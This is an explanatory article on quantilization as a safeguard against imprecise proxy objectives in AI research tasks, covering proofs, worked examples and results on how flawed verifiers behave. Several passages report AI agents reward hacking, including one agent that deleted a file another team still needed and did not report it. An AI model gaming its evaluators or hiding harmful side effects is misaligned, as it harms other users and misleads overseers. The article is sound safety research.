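# Quantilization as a way to tolerate imprecise objectives in research tasks

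## Research tasks with imprecise objectives, and what a quantilizer is

A quantilizer is an AI system designed to choose its action at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted range of actions, whereas a conventional design would take the single highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, proposed this design in a paper that MIRI announced in November 2015. Taylor wanted to limit the harm an AI system does when its score leaves out something people care about.

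Research is a hard case of that problem. AI companies want their systems to do research, including on AI safety, but nobody can state exactly what makes research good. A system that does research therefore works towards a score that is wrong in places, and the people who wrote the score do not know where.

### Why research systems work towards a proxy

A computer can check whether a program has sorted a list or whether a formal proof is valid. There is no such test for "find a useful safety method", because a method's usefulness depends on which dangers turn out to be real, what other people later build with it, and whether it still works on future AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two examples from AI safety research. Research on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, often has to forecast risks from future systems. Research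 on detecting deception has to determine what a model believes and intends, which is itself difficult.

Designers work around this by supplying a proxy objective, a score that only approximates what they want. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) includes this substitution in its formal description of such systems. It represents the true quality of a piece of research as a function that nobody can compute, and uses an "evaluator" in its place. Akhbari counts the evaluator as part of the system, and as the part most open to gaming, because the system optimizes it directly.

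The stand-in can be a rating from a human or AI judge, a benchmark result, or a prediction of impact. *TastyBench*, a test of whether language models can recognise promising research, ranks papers by citation velocity, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's citation counts in fixed time windows. This measure needs no expert, and across ordinary papers it probably tracks how much a result helped other people's work, but it also rewards papers on fashionable subjects. Benchmark results have a similar weakness, since a method can score well by being tuned to the benchmark's quirks.

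### Goodhart's law at the extremes

A proxy with flaws like these can still be a good guide for choosing among a few honest proposals, but it becomes unreliable when a powerful system searches for the highest score it can get. Goodhart's law is the usual summary: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. AI researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

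*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how this happens in training. At first, high scores go along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the system towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Because the evaluator learned little about such output, superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. A flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and the fabrication is easier to produce.

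This is the extreme-value form of Goodhart's law, often called extremal Goodhart, in which a measure that tracks the goal over the ordinary range stops tracking it at the far end. Each score can be treated as merit plus error. Among ten proposals from competent people, the errors are modest, and the top scorer is probably one of the better ones. Among ten million candidates, including kinds that no person would write, a few may have an enormous error because they happen to hit a blind spot in the judge. If that error can exceed any difference in merit between ordinary proposals, the top scorer will be one of those few, and a better search will find them more reliably.

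So the worst failures should be near the top of the ranking and rare in ordinary practice. Quantilization relies on both of these conditions.

### How imprecise the proxies are now

The most direct measurement for safety research comes from TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), which tests how well AI models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher would prefer. Baig and colleagues took 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, infer questions that could have motivated them. They added some questions of their own, then had the same model write 135 new proposals in answer to the final 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four people judged each set, first alone and then again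 after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, scored them at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both judgements. With a limit on how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the proposal the researcher preferred 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chance could explain every other model's result, and with so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Other researchers' scores agreed with the researcher's preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

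The human side of the comparison is less reliable than 77% suggests. Before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 83% when Baig and colleagues counted only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but that covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that raters had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, and suspected that neither the raters nor the models had enough time or means to reach a considered opinion. The complaint is fair, and longer deliberation might well bring experts closer together. Until someone shows that it does, "what an expert would prefer" is a noisy target for an AI judge to imitate.

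The models' errors were partly systematic, which is a bigger problem than noise because random errors tend to average out. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to dwell on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. A research system scored by such a judge could raise its score by echoing the question, without having a better idea. More encouragingly, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and the team thinks future models could close the gap with people.

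TASTE measures errors of judgement in a setting where nobody is trying to exploit them. The broadest current figures on how agents behave when pursuing a result come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark tests 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), but far too narrow to account for the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

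In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The deletion fully met the stated goal of freeing up space. The other team's loss is an example of a hidden cost (written c), which is harm that the proxy objective does not measure.

The low rates at the top of the table show that training can make this recognisable sort of cheating uncommon, but the proxy may still differ from the intention. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models at length, found GPT-6.2 Astra "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", and adds in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that this might not match the user's intent. This is one reviewer's impression, but it concerns the model with the lowest measured rate.

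Cheating is hard to catch afterwards, especially in research. Meta's HackBench, described by 杨 (2026) in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, collects 169 records of AI agents doing research, 41 with cheating that arose by itself and 128 with cheating that the team inserted. A typical record has more than a million characters and about 264 commands, of which usually one is the cheat. The best model at finding the cheating, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which falls both when a model misses cheats and when it flags legitimate commands. All but one of the other models scored below 53.

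### Maximizing, satisficing, imitating

A designer who cannot make the proxy exact can still change how the system uses it. The standard theoretical model of an agent is a maximizer, which takes the action with the highest expected score, even if that score is highest only because of an error in the proxy.

Satisficing is the classic alternative to maximizing. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice", to describe accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. It is incomplete as a safety measure because a threshold determines which options are acceptable but not which of them the agent will take. The highest-scoring option meets every threshold that any option can meet, so a satisficer can still choose it. An agent told to reach a good-enough score might even build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to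 reach the score.

An imitator, at the other extreme, ignores the proxy and draws its action from the range of things a trusted person might have done. Its hidden harms are those of ordinary human practice, and it is only as useful as that practice, apart from whatever it gains by being faster or cheaper.

A quantilizer combines imitation and maximization. It needs a base distribution (γ), which is a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those qualified people would produce when given the task. A proxy objective (U) ranks these actions, and a selection fraction (q) sets how much of the ranking to keep. The system then draws at random from the top fraction q, preserving the actions' relative probabilities under the base distribution. Setting q to 1 gives pure imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that the base distribution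 could produce.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing and explains what the base distribution adds. An AI system meant to reduce cancer rates could score well by increasing some other fatal illness. Hardly any human researcher would propose that, so a distribution based on human behaviour gives it very little weight, and a quantilizer is correspondingly unlikely to choose it, however high it scores. Likewise, a satisficer could hand the task to a maximizer, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if people rarely do. Taylor presented the paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in February 2016.

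### An example with a thousand proposals

Suppose a laboratory wants a plan for detecting deception in language models, and 1,000 qualified researchers each spend a week writing one. The base distribution gives each plan an equal chance of being drawn. An AI judge rates the plans, and its rating is the proxy objective. Five of the plans rest on pilot results that their writers made up. The judge cannot detect this, and it gives those five the highest ratings because the invented results look impressive. The hidden cost is the six months that the laboratory would waste by following one of them.

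An imitator picks a plan at random from the whole pile and has a 0.5% chance of getting a fabricated one. A maximizer takes the top-rated plan and gets a fabricated one every time. A quantilizer with a selection fraction of 0.1 picks at random from the top hundred, so its risk is 5%. The 95 honest plans in that hundred are ones the judge preferred to most of the rest, so they should be better than a typical plan if the judge's ratings carry any information about merit. With a selection fraction of 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top ten, and the risk rises to 50%.

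The example deliberately puts every bad plan at the very top of the ranking, and the risk still grows only tenfold at a selection fraction of 0.1 and a hundredfold at 0.01. MIRI reports that expected cost can grow by at most these multiples, whatever the proxy gets wrong. MIRI also acknowledges in the announcement that much depends on the choice of base distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when the ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes the quantilizer in its entry as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

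### Where opinions divide

Proponents value the guarantee because it only requires serious hidden costs to be rare in the base distribution, so designers don't need to list what the proxy leaves out. Sceptics answer that if the selection fraction is large enough to keep a catastrophe unlikely, the system is barely more useful than the people it copies. Others agree that optimization needs a limit but would set it differently, by penalising distance from a reference model, keeping the best of a fixed number of samples, or treating uncertain scores pessimistically.

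Evidence or mathematics could settle much of the disagreement. One question is whose research, done under what conditions, would make a base distribution safe enough to trust and good enough to be worth selecting from. Another is how much better the top tenth or hundredth of draws is than a typical draw, which will vary between kinds of research. A project also takes many steps, and a risk that is acceptable once may not be acceptable a thousand times over. Finally, a laboratory would have to draw from a model trained on samples of human research rather than from the true distribution, and the model's mistakes could be among the very outputs that the proxy ranks highest.

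## The case for quantilizing: a bound on hidden cost

Most of the case for quantilizing rests on two proofs in Taylor's paper, which use little more than addition and multiplication. The first is short and gives the tenfold and hundredfold limits that MIRI reports. The second shows that, if a designer knows only the average hidden cost of ordinary work, no other way of choosing gives a higher score for the same worst-case cost.

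### How the selection works

Take a finite list of actions, each with a weight under the base distribution γ and a proxy score U. An action can be as large as a whole research paper. To build a q-quantilizer, rank the actions by score and work down from the top, adding up their weights until the total reaches q. The action at which this happens is the boundary action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the probability Q(a) of each action in three cases:

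- Above the boundary, Q(a) = γ(a)/q.
- The boundary action gets whatever probability is left, which is 1 minus the sum of γ(a)/q over the actions above it.
- Below the boundary, Q(a) = 0.

Suppose an AI judge has scored five draft papers. Its scores for the first four are accurate. It gives the fifth a very high score for results that were invented, and a laboratory that relied on that paper would lose 20 points' worth of time and money.

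| Draft | Base weight | Proxy score | Hidden cost | Probability at q = 0.2 | Probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.04 | 6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| E (fabricated) | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

At q = 0.2, drafts C, D and E fill the selection exactly, so each becomes five times as likely as before. At q = 0.1, D and E each become ten times as likely and together account for half the probability. Draft C, the boundary action, gets the other half, which is about 3.3 times its base probability.

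A quantilizer requires a rule for handling ties, which would be common with a judge that gives whole marks from 1 to 5. Carey follows Taylor in ordering tied actions arbitrarily. The formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) avoids this arbitrary choice by dividing the leftover probability among the actions tied at the boundary, in proportion to their base weights. The proofs below work with either rule.

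### Why hidden cost grows by at most 1/q

The density ratio of an action a is its probability under the chosen policy, Q(a), divided by its probability under the base distribution, γ(a). A q-quantilizer keeps this ratio at or below 1/q for every action, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Actions ranked above the boundary action have Q(a) = γ(a)/q by definition, and actions ranked below it have Q(a) = 0, so only the boundary action needs checking. The boundary action and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, because the running total reaches q at the boundary action. Their values of γ(a)/q therefore add up to at least 1. The boundary action receives 1 minus the sum of these values for the actions above it, which is at most its own γ(a)/q.

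The cost bound takes one more line. Multiply each action's probability by its hidden cost c(a) and add up the results. Costs are zero or more, so replacing Q(a) with the larger quantity γ(a)/q can only raise the total:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = k/q

Here k is the base cost, the expected hidden cost of a single draw from γ. For the five drafts, k is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1 when q is 0.2 and at most 2 when q is 0.1. The expected cost equals the limit in both cases because the one bad draft is ranked first.

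The proof doesn't depend on which action carries the cost or why the proxy missed it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected any of the apples.

Expected score and expected hidden cost both rise as q falls, but at different rates:

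| Strategy | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 2.04 | 0.2 | 1.84 |
| q = 0.5 | 3.08 | 0.4 | 2.68 |
| q = 0.2 | 4.70 | 1.0 | 3.70 |
| q = 0.1 | 5.40 | 2.0 | 3.40 |
| q = 0.05 | 6.80 | 4.0 | 2.80 |
| q = 0.02 | 8.00 | 10.0 | −2.00 |
| Maximizer | 10.00 | 20.0 | −10.00 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.2 does twice as well as imitation, while the maximizer does disastrously. *Embedded Agency* warns that a designer can keep lowering q and see apparent improvement until the system fails, possibly suddenly, and the lower rows support this. When q drops from 0.05 to 0.02, the score rises from 6.8 to 8, so someone watching only the score would think the change had helped.

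*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The bound covers building a new agent like any other action, so the bound helps if that action is rare or harmless under γ. In AI research, people train new agents all the time, and the base cost has to include whatever those agents go on to do.

### Why no other strategy does better

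Suppose the designer knows k but not which actions carry the cost. The cautious approach is to judge a strategy by its worst case, as if an adversary could see the strategy and then place the hidden cost where it would do the most harm, while keeping the base cost at k.

Let S be any strategy and R its largest density ratio. The expected cost of S is at most Rk, by the same arithmetic as before. The adversary can reach this bound by choosing the action a with the largest ratio, assigning it a cost of k/γ(a), and assigning zero cost to every other action. The base cost is still k, and the expected cost of S is S(a) × k/γ(a) = Rk. A strategy's worst-case cost is therefore exactly k times its largest density ratio. If S ever takes an action that has no weight under γ, its worst-case cost has no limit.

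A designer who will accept a worst-case cost of k/q must then keep every density ratio at or below 1/q, so each action a can have probability at most γ(a)/q. To maximize the expected score under these caps, the designer gives the best-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This strategy is the q-quantilizer. Any other strategy within the caps gives some probability to a lower-ranked action while a higher-ranked one is still below its cap. Moving that probability to the higher-ranked action would raise the expected score, or leave it unchanged if the two actions tie.

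The five drafts illustrate the advantage. A designer wary of draft E might always take draft C, which scores 4. That strategy has a density ratio of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and so a worst-case cost of 1.33. A quantilizer with q = 0.15 has the same worst-case cost but an expected score of 4.93. Always taking draft D would be best, with a score of 6 and no hidden cost, but the designer cannot tell D from E. If D were the bad one, the cost would be 5.

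Picking a single action looks much worse when the actions are realistic. A research paper runs to thousands of words, and a qualified person has almost no chance of writing any particular sequence of them, so a strategy that settles on one paper has an enormous density ratio. Carey points out more generally that, as the number of actions approaches a continuum, every strategy that settles on one action has unbounded losses. This includes algorithms that choose the action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. A quantilizer avoids this only because it spreads its probability over very many papers.

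The same reasoning gives a rule for choosing q. A quantilizer's guaranteed value is its expected score minus k/q, which equals the sum of weight times score over the selected actions, minus k, all divided by q. This is a kind of average, so admitting another action raises it exactly when that action's score is above the current guarantee. With only D and E selected, the guarantee is 2.8. Admitting draft C, which scores 4, raises it to 3.7. Admitting draft B, which scores 2, would then lower it. The designer needs a figure for k to apply this rule, but doesn't need to know which draft is bad.

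### How precise the objective must be

Taylor's theorem also answers a question about the objective itself. Treat the proxy U as an estimate of an action's true value, U*, and let η be the average amount by which U overestimates U* on draws from γ, counting zero wherever it does not overestimate. The overestimate is never negative, so it can take the place of the hidden cost in the proof, with η as the base cost. It follows that

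expected true value ≥ expected proxy score − η/q

To keep the possible loss within L, the designer needs η to be at most qL, so the required precision rises in proportion to 1/q. For the five drafts, η is 0.2, which limits the possible loss to 1 when q is 0.2. To keep the same limit when selecting from the top hundredth, the designer would need a judge with an η of 0.01, which is twenty times as precise.

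This requires much less than a correct objective. The proxy only has to be nearly right on average over ordinary human work. It can be wildly wrong about papers that no person would write, and it can even make a few large errors within the ordinary range. An error of 100,000 points adds only 0.1 to η if it affects one paper in a million. This suits research, where people can say roughly what makes a normal paper good but can't list all the ways they might misjudge a strange one.

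The usual measures of AI judges do not give η. The best model's 60% accuracy on the TASTE benchmark is the share of pairs in which it picked the proposal that an expert preferred. But η depends on the size of a judge's errors, so a judge that is wrong about four pairs in ten by small margins could have a lower η than one that is right about nearly all of them but hugely overestimates a few proposals.

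The rule also gives a very loose guarantee when the judge's errors are everyday noise. Suppose the true merit of papers and the judge's errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. The top tenth of papers by score will then average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in true merit, which is a useful gain. Yet the rule guarantees only that their average is no more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, because it allows for the possibility that all of the judge's overestimates fell on the selected papers. Designers would do better to handle everyday noise with ordinary statistics and keep the worst-case rule for rare, large errors.

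Those are the hardest errors to measure. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone could estimate the expected error or decide what level of risk is acceptable. For a yes-or-no harm such as fabrication, an audit can partly answer the first question. If careful auditors examine 300 randomly drawn human papers and find no fabrication, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Selecting the top tenth could then raise the risk to 10%. To show that the risk is below 1%, the auditors would need about 3,000 clean papers at q = 0.1 and about 30,000 at q = 0.01. These figures assume that auditors recognise every fabrication they examine. Even audits of this size would reveal little about a harm that occurs once in a million papers and is big enough to dominate the average.

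### When research is better than it looks

So far, whatever the proxy misses has been a cost. Carey drops that assumption in the robust reward problem, where an action's performance is the sum of its proxy score and a hidden value that can be positive or negative. The designer supplies demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution, and the hidden value is known only to average at least −k over them. This bound reflects the idea that a good teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it.

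Carey asks which strategy guarantees the best performance against every hidden value that fits this description. The answer depends on how high or low the hidden value of a single action can be.

Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden value has a ceiling. If the ceiling is zero, hidden value is never positive and the earlier bound applies. This is true of one of Carey's test tasks, a pinball game where the hidden value is a penalty for trapping the ball. If the ceiling is a positive number B, the expected hidden value can fall as low as −(k + (1 − q)B)/q. The extra term is there because unnoticed benefits among the rejected actions can offset harms among the selected ones in the overall average. Suppose any draft might be worth up to one point more than the judge thinks. The rejected drafts, A and B, make up 80% of the base distribution and could add 0.8 to the average hidden value.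 The selected drafts could then each be worth 5 points less than the judge thinks, and the overall average would still be −0.2. At q = 0.2, a ceiling of one point therefore raises the possible loss from 1 to 5, which is more than the expected score of 4.7.

If hidden value instead has a floor and no ceiling, no strategy can guarantee more than the better of pure optimization and pure imitation. Suppose no draft can be more than 5 points worse than it looks. The maximizer then guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, imitation guarantees 1.84, and the quantilizer with q = 0.2 guarantees only 4.7 − 5 = −0.3. If a draft can be 20 points worse than it looks, the maximizer's guarantee falls to −10, and imitation is the best choice.

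If hidden cost has neither a floor nor a ceiling, imitating the demonstrators is the only strategy with any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. An adversary can attach an arbitrarily large harm to the first and a matching benefit to the second without changing the average cost over the demonstrations.

Carey's theorems require an upper limit on hidden benefit. A single action can be arbitrarily harmful as long as the average hidden cost stays at k. This condition is easy to get backwards. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, mistakenly wrote that the guarantee requires an upper limit on each action's hidden cost.

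Research does not obviously have such a bound. A dull-looking paper can found a field, and a judge that favours impressive results will tend to miss it. Taken at face value, this puts research in the last of Carey's cases, where a designer should imitate.

That conclusion doesn't always hold, because it depends on what the designer knows. Benefits cancel harms in an average of hidden value, but a designer who can quantify the harms separately needs no ceiling. The precision rule already works this way. Because η counts only overestimates, a paper can be better than it looks by any amount without loosening the bound of η/q. Unforeseen benefits do change the comparison with imitation. If draft A were secretly worth 7 points instead of 1, imitation would be worth 4.84 on average. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 would still be worth 3.7, exactly as guaranteed, but it would be the worse choice because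 it never picks draft A.

Whether a laboratory can estimate gross harm depends on the kind of harm. An estimate seems feasible for fabricated data or wasted computing time in drafts that people read before acting on them. The long-run effects of published research are harder to handle, because a result can protect people or help someone build a weapon. These benefits and harms may nearly cancel in the net average even though each is enormous. Gross harm is then so large that dividing it by q gives a useless bound. This is one form of the weakness that MIRI concedes, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

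Another approach is to assume something about how widely hidden value varies. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They assume that, in the situations a trusted reference policy tends to reach, the true reward has a known correlation, r, with the proxy and a fixed mean and spread. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward consistent with these assumptions. The true reward can be higher or lower than the proxy, so they need no one-sided condition. In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalised distance from the reference policy but relied on a single proxy.

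The penalty in their formula grows with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared gap between the density ratio and 1. For a q-quantilizer this divergence is at most 1/q − 1, so the penalty is at most a fixed multiple of √(1/q − 1). Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth multiplies this limit by about 3.3, while Taylor's limit of k/q rises tenfold.

This approach requires a stronger assumption. A fixed spread limits how bad a rare event can be, and designers are least likely to know the size of rare disasters. Correlation is also sensitive to rare errors. Across the five drafts, the correlation between the judge's score and the true value is only 0.29, although the judge is exactly right about 99% of the base distribution. Liu and colleagues also face the same limitation as Taylor and Carey, which is that the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad for behavior the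 reference policy never produces.

### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper includes another idea, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, and it seems to offer a better tradeoff than the ones above. The designer specifies a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact, without requiring low impact overall. MIRI describes this as a way to get more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional rise in cost.

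Readers have found this hard to follow. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that the mathematical condition at the end of Taylor's section on targeted impact is the same as the one in the section before it, and so produces the same algorithm. It asks where any improvement would come from. The replies discuss other points but don't answer this question.

One possible reading that explains both the promise and the puzzle is that the algorithm is the same but the hidden cost covers less. Suppose a laboratory wants a much better method for detecting deception and does not want its shared computers or its other projects disturbed. It could count only disturbance as the hidden cost. If researchers rarely cause any, k is small, and the quantilizer's expected disturbance is at most k/q. The bound doesn't limit how much the detection method may improve, so the impact there can be as large as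 the base distribution allows.

On this reading, targeted impact leaves the link between q and cost as tight as before. The theorem limits harm but not benefit, and targeted impact would help most where the top-scoring fraction of human work is many times better than the average. It also brings back some of the specification work that quantilizing was supposed to avoid, because someone has to say which effects belong to the task and which are side effects. A cost that covers only disturbance would leave out a fabricated detection result, because the fabrication would be part of the task.

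## The sceptical case: how much usefulness the bound gives up

Sceptics think the base distribution limits a quantilizer's usefulness enough to rule out much of the research people most want from AI. Taylor's proof of the bound on hidden cost relies on that cost never being negative. Many benefits, such as the probability of solving a problem, are never negative either, so the same proof limits them too. If a draw from the base distribution brings an average benefit of b, a q-quantilizer brings at most b/q on average, however good its proxy is.

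### Success and catastrophe rise together

Suppose that a draw from the base distribution solves a problem with probability p and causes a catastrophe with probability k. To be generous to the quantilizer, suppose too that its proxy ranks every solution above every failure. Selecting from the top fraction q then succeeds with probability p/q, provided q is at least p. A designer who wants success with probability s must therefore set q = p/s. Putting this into Taylor's limit of k/q gives

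probability of catastrophe ≤ s × k/p

How safe the base distribution needs to be depends on how hard the task is. Suppose k, the chance that an attempt from the base distribution is catastrophic, is one in a million. If one qualified attempt in a hundred solves the problem, a quantilizer that succeeds half the time has to sample from the top 1/50 of attempts (q = 1/50), and its risk of catastrophe is at most one in 20,000. If only one attempt in a million solves the problem, q has to be 1/500,000, and the bound on its risk rises to one in two. That guarantee is worthless, even though the people supplying the attempts are as careful as before. To get back to one in 20,000, the designer would need a base distribution with a k of one in ten billion, and auditors would have to examine about 30 billion attempts without finding a catastrophe to confirm it.

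The ratio k/p is the number of catastrophes people would cause per success if they carried out every attempt. In the worst case, a quantilizer causes as many catastrophes per success as the people it copies. This may be acceptable for a problem that people solve routinely, because society already tolerates that ratio, but nobody has ever taken the risk involved in solving a problem that would take a million attempts.

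The actual risk could be far lower than the bound. If catastrophes are scattered through the ranking regardless of score, the risk stays at one in a million for any q, and the quantilizer is much safer per success than people are. The sceptic can reply that the designer doesn't know whether catastrophes are scattered this way, and chose to quantilize because they suspected that the worst outputs gather at the top.

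Carey ran a small test of how much usefulness quantilizers keep in practice, using three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot had to travel forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. Carey compared reinforcement learners that maximized the proxy, imitators trained on human play, and quantilizers trained on the top-scoring 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of that play. In all three tasks, the maximizers earned high proxy scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them. Only the hopping robot trained on the top 1% did much better than its imitator. In a driving task and in pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball is the only task of the three for which the theory offers a guarantee. Scarce data may be part of the explanation, since Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, and the top 1% of those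 is about four games.

### When the judge accepts wrong answers

No judge of research ranks every solution above every failure. Let f be the probability that a draw from the base distribution is wrong but scores as high as a real solution. The top-scoring group then has total probability p + f, and a fraction p/(p + f) of it is correct. Stronger selection can't raise this fraction, because the judge can't tell the group's correct and incorrect members apart. Lowering q below p + f only loosens the limit on hidden cost.

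If p and f are both one in a hundred, the chance of success is at most 50%. If p is one in a million and f is still one in a hundred, the chance is at most one in 10,000. On hard problems p is small, which both weakens the guarantee against catastrophe and lets false positives outnumber solutions.

Experiments with language models show this ceiling. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models rewrite programs until they passed a set of unit tests, then ran a more thorough hidden set on the results. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. The team also assigned a reward of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong one that passed the first set. Even ignoring the cost of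 computing, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and it could be zero when the penalty exceeded the reward.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the general case, in which the verifier also rejects some correct answers. Success levels off at the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct sample 98% of the time, but its most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time. Adding judges may not help much, because their mistakes coincide. On a related test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. When scores are graded instead of pass or fail, the ceiling is the precision at the very top of the score range. Iyengar notes that this can be higher or lower than the average precision among accepted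 answers.

Verifier errors can remove most of the benefit of choosing among many answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered 21% of school mathematics problems correctly on a single try. Keeping the best of 32 answers raised this to 77% with a perfect verifier, 53% when the verifier gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and 29% when it did so 30% of the time. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer was no better than a coin flip. If all the problems had been equally hard, accuracy with 10% errors could have reached about 70%. The shortfall suggests that harder problems, for which the model produces few right answers, lowered the result.

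Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured that effect directly. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution, and had human experts check the accepted solutions. The experts found that 28% were wrong when two attempts were enough, and 49% when the model needed five to eight. AI judges put the error rate in the five-to-eight group at 24% or lower, so a laboratory that audited its verifier with another model would have badly underestimated it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also reports more false positives on harder benchmarks, and a gap between automatic and human marking that persists as the number of samples grows.

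### How much better the best research is

Most research is useful by degrees rather than simply succeeding or failing. Some papers are only a little more useful than others, and a few are worth hundreds of ordinary ones. A quantilizer's gain from selection therefore depends on how unequal the papers are in value.

The lognormal distribution is a common model for very unequal quantities. The logarithm of value follows a bell curve, and the standard deviation of that curve, σ, measures the inequality. If the proxy ranks papers perfectly, the average value of the top fraction q, as a multiple of the overall average, is

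Φ(σ − z)/q

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q above it, and Φ gives the share below a point. With σ = 1, the top 10% are worth 3.9 times the average paper, the top 1% about 9.2 times and the top 0.1% about 18 times. The limit on hidden cost rises 10, 100 and 1,000 times.

Citation counts give a measured σ to replace the assumed one. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Across 20 sets of papers, from nuclear physics to tropical medicine, the results fitted a lognormal with σ² of about 1.3, with individual sets ranging from 1.0 to 1.8. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (Evans, Hopkins and Kaube, 2011) found nearly the same figure for reasonably well-cited papers from a single institute and for preprints.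 *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) tested the claim of universality on a larger scale and found that many fields have similar distributions but quite a few do not, so 1.3 is a typical value that won't fit every field.

A real judge gains less because it ranks papers imperfectly. If the logarithms of its scores and of true value both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, σ in the formula shrinks to rσ. A judge that puts 60% of random pairs in the right order has an r of about 0.31. The best model on the TASTE benchmark did that well on pairs where an expert had a clear preference, so it might do worse on random pairs.

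| Share selected | Perfect judge, σ = 1 | Perfect judge, σ² = 1.3 | Judge right on 60% of pairs, σ² = 1.3 | Limit on hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Top 1% | 9.2 | 11.8 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 25.6 | 3.1 | 1,000 |

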